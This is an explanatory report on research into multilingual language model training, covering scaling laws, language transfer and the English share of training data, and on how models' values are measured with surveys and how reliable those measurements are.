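mT5 has an English-only counterpart, T5, which Google trained in much the same way and for the same number of tokens. Xue and colleagues compared the two on SQuAD, an English benchmark in which the model answers questions about a passage. The scores are F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Size | Parameters in mT5 | T5 (English only) | mT5 (101 languages) | Gap |
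|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 million | 87.2 | 84.7 | 2.5 |
| Base | 580 million | 92.1 | 89.6 | 2.5 |
| Large | 1.2 billion | 93.8 | 93.0 | 0.8 |
| XL | 3.7 billion | 95.0 | 94.5 | 0.5 |
| XXL | 13 billion | 96.2 | 95.6 | 0.6 |

T5 was trained on nearly 18 times as much English, but its lead was less than a point at the Large size and above. Xue and colleagues suggest that, past a certain size, a model may have enough capacity for 101 languages without much interference.

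Because the scores are so close to 100, the table somewhat understates how far mT5 trails T5. mT5's shortfall from 100 was 32% larger than T5's at the Base size, 10% larger at XL and 16% larger at XXL. The gap narrowed overall from Base to XXL, but it widened between XL and XXL.

Model size seems to matter in the same way after pretraining. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) varied how many languages were used to post-train models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. Adding languages generally helped or made no difference. The one clear decline was in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on a task that involved writing commands for other software.

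### A formula for the cost of another language

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, tried to turn the trade-off into a scaling law. They trained 774 models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. In 120 of those runs they varied the number of languages, from 4 to 50, and gave every language in a mixture the same share. They fitted this formula for the loss in any one language:

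L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

The symbols are:

- L is the model's loss in that language. L∞ is the part that would remain however large the model and however plentiful the text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of parameters, K is the number of languages, and D is the number of training tokens in that one language (not the total).
- A and B are fitted numbers that set the size of the two penalties, one for having a limited model and one for having limited text.
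- α and β are fitted numbers that set how fast those penalties shrink as the model and the text grow. **This α has nothing to do with the sampling exponent.**
- φ and ψ are fitted numbers that set how the penalties change as languages are added.

With one language (K = 1), the formula reduces to an ordinary scaling law. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Because φ is positive, each added language increases the loss due to the model's limited size, but because ψ is negative, it also slightly reduces the loss due to limited text, which is positive transfer.

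Suppose a developer has a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens in each of 10 languages, and wants to cover 40 languages without losing performance on the first 10.

1. Four times as many languages multiplies the model-size penalty by 4^0.11, or 1.16. To cancel this, the number of parameters has to grow by a factor of 4^(φ/α), which comes to 1.4. The new model needs 2.8 billion.
2. The text penalty falls to 4^−0.04, or 0.95, of what it was. Each language can therefore manage with less text, by a factor of 4^(ψ/β). This comes to 0.685, so 6.85 billion tokens per language are enough.
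3. Forty languages at 6.85 billion tokens each make 274 billion tokens, which is 2.74 times the original total.
4. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8 times.

If the developer kept the model and the total amount of training the same, each language would get a quarter of its former text, and both penalties would rise by about 16%.

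The curse in this formula is mild, since a model needs only 40% more parameters for four times as many languages. The saving from transfer is also small. Training a single 40-language model takes 3.8 times the compute of a 10-language model, mostly because of the extra text, while training four separate 10-language models would take 4 times.

The formula describes the average language in an even mixture. Longpre and colleagues fitted it without accounting for repeated text, which is questionable for their 50-language mixture because it includes languages with little online text, such as Ewe and Samoan.

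### Which languages help each other

The formula treats all languages alike, although a Spanish speaker would expect Portuguese to be more help than Chinese. Longpre and colleagues therefore also measured transfer between particular pairs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of one language, and another on an equal mix of that language and a second one. Then they counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss in the first language:

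score = (84 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion

If a bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the first language, as many as the single-language model used. The second language made no difference, so the score is 0. If the bilingual model needs only 63 billion tokens, the second language helped, and the score is 0.5. A negative score means the second language interfered.

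They measured around 80 language pairs directly. They estimated the rest of the scores in their 38-by-38 matrix from an experiment that took less compute, in which they trained an existing multilingual model further on one language and observed the effect on the others.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the matrix, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Taken at face value, these negative averages mean that a typical partner language slows learning, so the model needs about 11% more text in the first language when the partner shares its script and about 20% more when it doesn't. Badly matched pairs had a smaller negative effect on larger models.

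Two languages do not always help each other equally. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but the scores for Chinese and Farsi differ greatly depending on the direction. Across all pairs, how much one language helps another barely predicts how much the second helps the first.

Longpre and colleagues think script matters because languages with the same letters can share tokens. The pixel models fit this idea. They have no tokens to share, and adding languages in a familiar script worsened them just as much as adding languages in new scripts. Chang and colleagues' results fit it less well. In their small models, similar grammar explained 24.2% of the variation in how much a low-resource language gained, and adding shared vocabulary and geographical closeness raised this only to 26.4%. The two teams used very different model sizes and amounts of text,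 and neither result rules out the other.

The pattern of who helps whom seems fairly stable, at least among small models. Cao and colleagues measured transfer among six languages in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters. Leaving out each language's effect on itself, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.989. (Their scores only rank the helpers, so they can't show whether a language does harm.)

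### Four hundred languages

The strongest evidence against the curse comes from Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 40 billion were always English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 most common other languages in a web collection, depending on the model. They ran the series twice, once with the other languages in their natural proportions and once with a sampling temperature of 3.3 (a sampling exponent of 0.3).

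| Number of languages | English loss, natural proportions | English loss, temperature 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Training on sixteen times as many languages didn't change the loss on English when the proportions were natural. With flatter proportions, the loss rose by 0.032, which makes perplexity about 3% higher. Loss on the other languages also stayed level with natural proportions, and rose by up to about 0.1 with flatter ones. Part of that rise came from having less text in each language, since it was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of text in the earlier languages constant as they added more.

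The English benchmark scores are harder to interpret. They barely changed as languages were added, but they were about 50% with natural proportions and about 43% with flatter ones. The gap was there even at 25 languages, where the two English losses are almost identical. Foroutan and colleagues think English benefits from the extra German and French that natural proportions provide, but then one would expect the English loss to be lower with natural proportions too.

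Under natural proportions, the 375 languages added after the first 25 take up very little of the training because they have so little text. The flat column therefore shows that a developer can include hundreds of small languages at their natural size with almost no harm to the model's performance in other languages. It doesn't show that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn 400 languages well, and a language with a tiny fraction of a percent of the training may not gain much from being included.

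Foroutan and colleagues conclude that there are two problems. The "curse of capacity" is that a model can absorb only so much text of any kind. The "curse of data quality" is that flatter proportions give more weight to small languages, whose text is often noisy. The second is plausible, because much of the text filed under some small languages is mislabelled. But they did not vary quality on its own. English kept its 40 billion tokens, so its higher loss can't come from having less English. It could come from noise, from having less German and French, or from the model using more of its parameters for other languages.

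### Why the results differ

Most of these findings are compatible when we account for how much training each new language received. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so going from 25 languages to 50 meant that half of the training went to the added languages. In Foroutan and colleagues' natural mixtures, the added languages received very little. Their flatter mixtures fall in between, and so do the results. How much the languages compete therefore depends far more on the share of training the added ones take than on the number of languages.

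Model size explains much of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Chang and colleagues, who found by far the largest losses, used models about 65 times smaller than Foroutan and colleagues did. Xue and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues and the pixel-model team all found smaller losses in bigger models.

A mathematical result also counts against the idea that the curse is unavoidable. A model represents words and sentences as points in a space, with similar meanings close together. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of this space has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The proof covers only the arrangement of the points, not everything else a model has to learn, and training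 may not find the best arrangement. When the researchers measured real models, they did find a curse, which varied with the data, the compute and the method of testing.

### Giving languages their own parameters

If languages compete for parameters, one remedy is to give each language some parameters of its own. Pfeiffer and colleagues built a model, X-MOD, with a small module for each language in every layer. Swahili text passes through the Swahili modules and skips those for other languages. The languages share 270 million parameters, and each has another 7 million to itself. For comparison, Pfeiffer and colleagues also trained a model with a single module per layer, shared by all the languages, so that both models did the same amount of computation.

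X-MOD kept its performance as they added languages, while the ordinary model got worse. With 60 languages, it averaged 73.5% on XNLI compared with 72.5%. The difference was larger for Swahili, at 66.9% and 62.1%. Timing turned out to matter. When they took an ordinary multilingual model and added language modules after most of the training, the damage remained. (Sixty modules add up to 420 million parameters, so X-MOD avoids the curse partly by being a much bigger model that uses only a fraction of itself at a time.)

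In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 16 languages among copies of an existing 1.7-billion-parameter multilingual model and trained each copy further on only its own share. For comparison, they trained one copy on all 16 languages with the same total number of tokens.

Eight copies trained on two similar languages each worked best, with an average perplexity of 12.19, compared with 12.97 for the single model. All 16 languages improved. The bilingual copies also beat 16 single-language copies in every language except Swahili, which the grouping method had paired with Vietnamese. Adding one well-chosen language helped more than it interfered, even though adding all 15 others did harm.

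Changing the order of the languages takes less compute, but it doesn't seem to work. Foroutan and colleagues tried starting with English, or with a few large languages, and adding the others later. The remaining languages ended up with about the same loss whatever the order. English did better when it came first, but only because the model was trained on more English text overall.

A developer who cares about one language can also start from a multilingual model and train it further on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch, using 2-billion-parameter models in eight languages. The multilingual model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text. The collection they used contains 770 million tokens of Swahili, so a Swahili-only model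 would have to train on all of it nearly 190 times to reach even the lower figure.

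## How much of the training text is English, and what does that cost other languages?

The training text for mT5 was less than 6% English because its language proportions were flattened. The models behind chatbots usually learn from far more English, in some cases over 90%. This hurts other languages less than one might expect, since a small share of an enormous collection can still be a great deal of text. But it also means that a model can be good at Spanish even though it learned about the world mostly from English text.

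### Published shares

Developers who publish figures count in different ways. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020), an ancestor of ChatGPT, counts words. The paper on BLOOM (2022), a 46-language model built by the international collaboration BigScience, counts bytes, the units of computer storage. Meta published figures for Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), models that anyone can download.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Swiss model that covers 1,811 languages, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives the mixture for a further round of training on it. *SmolLM3* (Hugging Face, 2025) gives the mixture for another newer model, a small one meant for six European languages.

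| Model | English | Other languages | Tokens in training | Tokens in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 93% | 7% | 300 billion | about 20 billion |
| mT5 (2020) | 5.67% | 94% | about 1 trillion | about 940 billion |
| BLOOM (2022) | 30% | about 60% | 366 billion | about 220 billion |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.7% | about 2% | 2 trillion | about 40 billion |
| Llama 3 (2024) | not given | 8% | 15.6 trillion | about 1.2 trillion |
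| SmolLM3 (2025) | not given | 10–12% | 11.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| Apertus (2025) | about 56% | about 40% | 15 trillion | about 6 trillion |
| Gamayun (2025) | 37%, later 70% | not given | 2.5 trillion | not given |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026), text added to the smaller version | about 51%, later 31% | 29%, later 18% | 2.4 trillion | about 0.7 trillion |

(The last column is the share multiplied by the total, so it is only approximate. The English figures for the two Apertus models come from adding up the datasets in each mixture.)

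The shares often fall short of 100% because the collections also include computer code and mathematics. Llama 3's mixture was 17% code and 25% mathematics and reasoning, and Meta gave no separate figure for English. For Llama 2, Meta could not identify the language of 8.4% of the text, some of which was code. German was the largest identified language after English, at 0.17%.

SmolLM3's share is given as a range because it is unclear what Hugging Face's multilingual percentage is a percentage of. Hugging Face lists web text as 85% of the first stage of training, 75% of the second and 63% of the third, each time adding "12% multilingual". The overall multilingual share is 12% if that means 12% of all tokens, or just under 10% if it means 12% of the web text.

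Adding code and mathematics can also lower the non-English share without any shift toward English. When the further training of Apertus entered its final stage, the non-English share fell from 29% to 18% and English web text fell from about 51% to 31%, while code and mathematics rose from 15% to 41%. There was a little over half as much non-English web text as English web text both before and after the change.

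OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the language shares of their current models, so outsiders can't tell how much English went into the most widely used chatbots. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a paper on a model for the European Union's 24 official languages, classes leading models from all three companies as closed. It describes Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma as only partly open, because their developers release the models but say little about the training text. For example, Alibaba reports that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but not how much of the text was in each. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of such models often reveal little beyond the token count.

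European rules may lead developers to disclose slightly more about the languages in their training data. The EU AI Office's template for public summaries of training data includes a field for languages. Hugging Face filled it in for SmolLM3 as an example for others, and opened by saying that training focused on "6 EU languages plus others". A description that general shows which languages a developer cared about, but not how much of each the model was trained on.

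### Compared with the web and with the world's speakers

About half of all websites are in English, but only about a fifth of the world's people speak it. Compared with English's share of websites, GPT-3 and Llama 2 had far too much English, Apertus had slightly too much, and BLOOM had too little. Compared with its share of speakers, even BLOOM had too much, and mT5 is the only model in the table with too little.

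mT5's case shows how much a developer's choice can matter. Measured in tokens, 43% of its collection was English, according to figures from Xue and colleagues, but flattening left English a small minority of the training text. Apertus went the other way. Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the other 1,811 languages in roughly the proportions in which they occur on the web, without boosting the small ones.

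For the 20 largest languages, a quality filter kept the best 33% of the text, and later only the best 10%. The other languages had no such filter, so their text was sampled at random, at 33% and later 10%, to keep the ratios between languages the same. By the end of training, the collection held about a tenth of the text available in each of these smaller languages, some of which may have had very little to begin with. So the 40% for languages other than English mostly went to a handful of large ones.

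Many developers train on a much higher proportion of English than the web contains. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* puts English at over 90% of the training text of most small models. One reason is that the software that collects and cleans web pages works better for English than for most languages, so more of the English text remains usable.

Test scores also give developers a reason to add English. To choose text for later stages of training, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a partly trained model with 1.5 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens. They kept the original mixture in one run and replaced 30% of it in another with English web text that a filter had picked out as educational. The added English raised accuracy on English benchmarks from 45.2% to 46.2%. Accuracy on multilingual benchmarks also rose, from 44.3% to 44.6%, although the model saw nearly a third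 less text in other languages. The multilingual gain is too small to make much of, but there was no sign of a loss, so these scores would give a developer little reason to limit English.

### Share and amount

A language's share of training is one quantity, and the number of tokens the model sees in that language is another. GPT-3 and Llama 3 had almost the same share of non-English text, 7% and 8%. But Llama 3's training was about 50 times as long, so it saw around 60 times as much of it. More surprisingly, Llama 3 probably saw more non-English text than mT5 did, even though other languages made up 94% of mT5's training. (mT5 also spread its text over 100 other languages and repeated the scarce ones many times, so the comparison comes out differently for Swahili than for Spanish.)

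The fact that 90% of a model's training text is English doesn't by itself show that the model is poor at other languages. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the remaining 10% is 1.5 trillion tokens, more text than most models of 2020 were trained on in any language.

### What happens when English takes a larger share

Foroutan and colleagues tested the effect of the English share by training models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages, using the same text collection as mT5. They varied how much of the text was English and divided the rest among the other 29 languages with a sampling temperature of 3.3.

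The experiment had two designs. In the first, every model trained on 100 billion tokens in total, so more English meant less text in other languages. In the second, every model trained on 90 billion tokens in other languages, and English was added to that. The table shows how many billions of tokens each design implies at a few English shares.

| English share | Total fixed: English / others | Others fixed: English / others |
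|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| 20% | 20 / 80 | 22.5 / 90 |
| 40% | 40 / 60 | 60 / 90 |
| 60% | 60 / 40 | 135 / 90 |
| 80% | 80 / 20 | not tested |

When the total amount of training text was fixed, the loss in other languages stayed about level until English reached roughly 40–50% of the text, and then rose. (The paper gives 40% in its body and 50% in its chart captions.) When the amount of text in other languages was fixed, raising English to 60% did not increase their loss. The larger models showed the same pattern.

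The two models in the 60% row have the same language proportions, but one was trained on 40 billion tokens in other languages and the other on 90 billion. Only the first got noticeably worse at those languages, so the decline seems to come from the 50 billion missing tokens and not from the presence of English.

The second design doesn't rule out some harm from English. A model trained on 135 billion tokens of English and 90 billion tokens of other languages has trained for two and a half times as long as a model trained on only the 90 billion, and some of what it learned from the English probably helps in the other languages too. That help may be offsetting some interference from English.

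For a developer with a fixed computing budget, every English token takes the place of a token in another language. A developer who has already used all the Swahili text that exists wants to know whether adding more English will make the model worse at Swahili. Most large developers are in both situations. They could train on more Spanish if they gave up some English, but they soon run out of new Swahili text and can only repeat what they have.

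Benchmark scores in other languages did not fall in either design, even at the English shares where the loss rose, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the rise in loss. The increase may have been too small to affect performance on these tasks, or the tasks may have been too coarse to detect it.

We can't infer much about a model like Llama 2 from either design. The second stops at 60% English, and reaching 90% with the same amount of non-English text would have taken 900 billion tokens in total. Foroutan and colleagues also note that their models are far smaller than the leading ones. A larger model can make use of more text, so 90 billion non-English tokens might be enough for a model with 3 billion parameters but too few for one with 300 billion.

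The Gamayun team trained two models with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia, one on English alone and one on the same amount of English plus three other languages. The second was worse at predicting English text and at LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, so the extra languages hurt its English even though they replaced none of the English text. Foroutan and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding other languages does not hurt English if there is enough English. The models in the two studies differ somewhat in size and a good deal in the kind of text they were trained on, but it isn't obvious that this explains the disagreement.

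### English as a helper for other languages

If English text helps with other languages, a developer might wonder whether a closer relative would help more. Foroutan and colleagues tried this with Slavic languages and with languages in the Cyrillic alphabet. They gave a large part of the training to a "pivot", a high-resource language meant to support the others, and compared English, Russian and an equal mix of the two. (Their Slavic group includes Mongolian, which is not a Slavic language.)

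English and Russian worked about equally well as pivots when the pivot made up no more than half of the training text. At 60% and above, when little text remained for the other languages, Russian worked slightly better. A mix of the two gave the lowest loss. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English adds a wider range of subjects, while Russian adds vocabulary and grammar closer to those of the other languages, and that this closeness matters most when a language has almost no text of its own.

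Training on other languages also helps models with English. In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues trained models on 1,834 languages, leaving out English, and measured how well they predicted English text. The models did better when more of their training came from large languages and less from small ones. The researchers attribute this to the closeness of languages such as German and French to English. But English results correlated most strongly with results in Slavic languages (0.85), ahead of Germanic (0.80) and Romance ones (0.78), whereas closeness would lead us to expect stronger correlations with the Germanic and Romance languages. Web pages in any language tend to include stray English words and phrases, which may partly explain the results.

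The order in which languages were introduced made little lasting difference in Foroutan and colleagues' experiments, although the model got temporarily worse at earlier languages each time new ones were added. Gamayun's two-stage training seemed to help, but the comparison model was trained on less text in the other languages overall, which may explain its weaker results in them.

### Fluent in one language, informed by another

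Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which 90% are English and 1% are Spanish. That is 150 billion tokens of Spanish, more than Foroutan and colleagues used for 29 languages combined, and probably enough for the model to write good Spanish. But the 13.5 trillion English tokens outnumber the Spanish ones 90 to 1. Most of the model's training text about marriage, God or taxes is in English, even though it can discuss all three in Spanish.

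The developer can change the amount of Spanish without changing the ratio of English to Spanish, and vice versa. Doubling the whole collection doubles the amount of Spanish, but there are still 90 English tokens for each Spanish one. Halving the collection and raising Spanish to 2%, at the expense of English, keeps the amount of Spanish the same and cuts the ratio to about 45 to 1. The experiments above suggest that competence depends mainly on the amount, but they give no reason to assume that the same is true of values.

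A model can get by with relatively little Spanish text because much of what it learns in English carries over, as it did when mT5 was fine-tuned on XNLI in English only. What carries over may include facts and assumptions more common in English text than in Spanish. The Gamayun paper argues, citing earlier work, that models adapted to Russian from existing ones lack deep local knowledge of Russian culture, and that models trained on Russian from the beginning keep it better. Gamayun's developers had built such a model, so they had an interest in this conclusion.

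Training after pretraining can also push a model toward English. English made up a very small share of mT5's pretraining text, yet after Xue and colleagues trained it further on English questions and answers, it sometimes produced English when asked about passages in other languages. The answer should have been a phrase copied from the passage, but for a Spanish passage containing "seis años", the model produced "six years". Sometimes it changed language in the middle of a word. Mixing in one part multilingual text for every hundred parts English question-answering data reduced answers that did not appear in the passage by more than 70% in the two smallest models.

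The share of English in a model's pretraining text doesn't fully describe its exposure to English, because post-training data can also be mostly English. Even for EuroLLM-22B, a model built specifically for European languages, the post-training examples were 60% English, 20% other languages, and 20% code, mathematics and science.

Multilingual benchmarks can't show where a model's view of the world came from, partly because many of them are translations. MGSM, one of the tests in *EuroLLM-22B*, consists of 250 English school mathematics problems that people translated into ten languages. A good score in Spanish means the model can solve those problems in Spanish. INCLUDE, one of the benchmarks Foroutan and colleagues used, comes closer because it asks about regional knowledge, but its questions still have correct answers. A model could get full marks on both, and if it were then asked in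 Spanish how justifiable abortion is, its answer could be typical of Mexicans, Spaniards, Americans or no particular group.

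## How are a model's values measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

Giving a model survey questions and comparing its answers with people's is cheap and easy to repeat. But this method involves many small decisions about wording, answer options and scoring, which can change the result by as much as the difference between two countries.

### From questions to a score

Researchers first choose the questions, usually dropping those that only make sense for a person, such as questions about income or health. Liu and colleagues kept 144 World Values Survey items, and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) kept 160 that 59 countries had in common. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, kept 143 and changed "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often. The cultural map uses ten fixed items,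 so researchers can't drop the ones that don't apply to a model, such as those about signing petitions or national pride.

Next, researchers put each question to the model, usually with an instruction to reply with only a number. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same question can get a 7 one time and an 8 the next. Researchers can measure this spread by asking many times and counting the replies, or by reading the probability the model assigns to each option. Liu and colleagues instead asked each model to state a percentage for every option. Many studies don't measure the spread. Of the 25 studies in Libovický's table, ten took a single reply to each prompt. In Libovický's own tests, the average stabilized after about 100 replies.

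Finally, they compare the replies with each country's respondents, using one of several scores:

- The difference between averages. Rescale every answer to run from 0 to 1, subtract the country's average from the model's, square the result, and take the mean over all questions.
- Distance on the cultural map, which is the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's.
- Correlation, which measures whether the model and the country rate the same things high and low. If a country's averages on three questions are 2, 4 and 6 and the model's are 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model is three points higher every time.
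- Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the whole distribution of answers. It is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no answer in common.

Suppose half of a country's respondents say that most people can be trusted, the other half say that you need to be careful, and a model always picks "can be trusted". The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes four steps:

1. Average the two distributions, which gives 75% and 25%.
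2. Measure how far the respondents are from that average: 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.21 bits.
3. Do the same for the model: 1 × log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.42 bits.
4. Take the mean of the two, which is 0.31 bits.

Researchers often subtract this from 1 to get a similarity, which here is 0.69. Others take the square root before subtracting, which gives 0.44 for the same answers, so readers need to know which version a paper uses.

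### One model, many people

The scores can conflict sharply, because a model tends to give nearly the same answer every time while a country's people disagree with each other. For example, on a question with a scale from 1 to 10, half of a country's people might answer 1 and the other half 10. The last column of the table shows the score Liu and colleagues use. To calculate it, they take the average number of steps the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, divide by the largest possible number of steps, and subtract the result from 1.

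| Model's replies | Squared difference of averages (0 is best) | Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 is best) | Alignment score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Half 1, half 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model that always answers 5 gets an almost perfect result on the first score and the worst possible result on the second, because nobody in the country answered 5. The model that always answers 1 gives the same answer as half the population. Which one is closer to the country's values depends on what you want from the model.

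Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) point out in *Polyglots or Multitudes?* that the distribution of a model's answers may not be comparable to the distribution of people's answers. A hundred replies from one model are not equivalent to replies from a hundred people. Asking the model for percentages avoids getting nearly the same answer every time, but it comes close to asking how people would answer, which tests the model's knowledge of public opinion rather than its values.

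People's answers to different questions are also correlated. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický checked whether models reproduce these links by correlating the answers to every pair of questions, first across human respondents and then across a model's repeated conversations. The setup whose average answers were closest to Americans' used a small Mistral model. But its answers were too rigidly consistent, and its pattern of correlations was further from the American one than any two human populations' patterns were from each other.

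The measured values of the same Mistral model depended heavily on how its tokens were selected. In both cases, the model wrote out its reasons before answering. When tokens were sampled partly at random, its squared difference from Americans was 0.022, about the same as the difference between some Western countries. When the most likely token was always selected, the difference was 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

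### How much of an answer is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a model's answer reflects the model and how much reflects chance and wording. They gave 12 models the map's ten items and compared the results with those of 88 countries. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small open ones, including AceGPT, which targets Arabic speakers, and several from China.

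Each model received every item with 30 different instructions. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent ("an average human being", "a world citizen" and so on) with three tones. The neutral tone just told the model to respond, the friendly one added phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one told it to answer "directly and decisively". Nguyen and Ahmad also repeated one neutral prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that start off a model's random choices. From all this they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

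ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers over the ten repeats, σ_prompt is the spread over the 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the spread among the different models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. Some examples:

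| Model and question | σ_seed | σ_prompt | σ_culture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, importance of God | 1.48 | 0.99 | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, homosexuality | 0 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini, abortion | 0 | 0 | 1.46 | 0 |
| AceGPT-7B, abortion | 4.12 | 3.97 | 1.46 | 5.56 |

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough answers, and exceeded 2 in 14. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini's on two, so larger models were not always steadier.

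Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the cultural map, more than half the distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o's default answers and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11 units.

The count of 49 depends on how Nguyen and Ahmad defined the ratio. They added the two kinds of noise, which they describe as a conservative upper bound. If the two are independent, the usual method is to square them, add them and take the square root, which would lower Yi-6B's ratio from 1.30 to 0.94.

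The denominator, σ_culture, matters more. Despite its name, it measures the spread among models, not among countries. If all 12 models gave similar answers to a question that divides the world's countries, even a little noise would produce a high ratio. A ratio above 1 therefore means that a model is hard to tell apart from other models, though it may still be easy to tell apart from people in a particular country, such as Ethiopia.

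A low ratio can also mislead. The question about homosexuality was among the more reliable ones, partly because four of the models always answered 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of the 29 other wordings differently from the first.

### Refusals and the limits of repetition

Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B refused the one on national pride. Placing a model on the map requires answers to all ten questions, so Nguyen and Ahmad left both models off it. They did not count a refusal as an answer with no spread, because that would have made the models that refuse most look the most reliable.

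Models refuse more often on contested subjects, where developers train them to be careful and where countries differ most. Some of the worst ratios also come from questions that models partly refused to answer. For example, AceGPT-7B's ratio of 5.56 on abortion is based on only five usable replies out of ten repeats and nine out of 30 wordings.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the measurement noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused to answer the survey's own wording. That question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to "How important is God", the median fell to 0.95.

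All the questions were in English, even for models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers, so the study doesn't measure how steady those models' answers are in their main languages. Claude's developer offers no control over the random seed, so σ_seed came out as 0 on every question and Claude's variability figures are too low.

Nguyen and Ahmad stress that their ratio tests reliability (whether repeated measurements agree), not validity (whether they measure what they are supposed to). *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) illustrates the difference. It tested JEV, a model that outputs a probability for each answer option instead of text, on a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores countries on six dimensions. JEV's answers hardly changed over 30 repeats, with a reliability of 0.997 out of 1. But its answers were less long-term-oriented when it was told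 to answer as Saudis than as Americans, whereas Hofstede's published scores rate Saudi Arabia as more long-term-oriented than the United States.

### Changing the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models' answers shift with changes in question format that should make no difference. They put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, varying whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to give an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data.

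GPT-4o has reportedly valued human lives differently depending on nationality. In a follow-up test with four answer options, each favouring one country or the other, it did prefer some countries. When given a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that every time. The forced choice may have picked up a real but very slight preference, but the four-option result alone would give readers a much more alarming picture.

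Khan and colleagues tested two further assumptions. The first is that a model that resembles a culture on some issues will resemble it on others. When they grouped countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This was true both for human data and for models answering as people from each country. The second assumption is that prompts can make models answer like people from a particular country. With a standard prompt of this kind, models were on average about six times as far from the human populations as those populations were from each other. With an optimised prompt, they were about twice as far.

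Other researchers have found the same sensitivity to format. Labat and colleagues asked 24 questions in 5,760 versions each, using every order of the five answers, letters or numbers as labels, three ways of ending the prompt, and eight languages. The most consistent of more than thirty models gave its most common answer only 59% of the time, though the figure was 77% after they merged all degrees of agreement into one answer and all degrees of disagreement into another. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that answers sometimes changed with the capital letter in "God" or the spelling of "organisation".

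### Multiple choice and free text

Most people never give a chatbot a multiple-choice survey. They ask for advice or for help with a letter, and a model that picks one option on a survey may write something quite different in an open-ended response.

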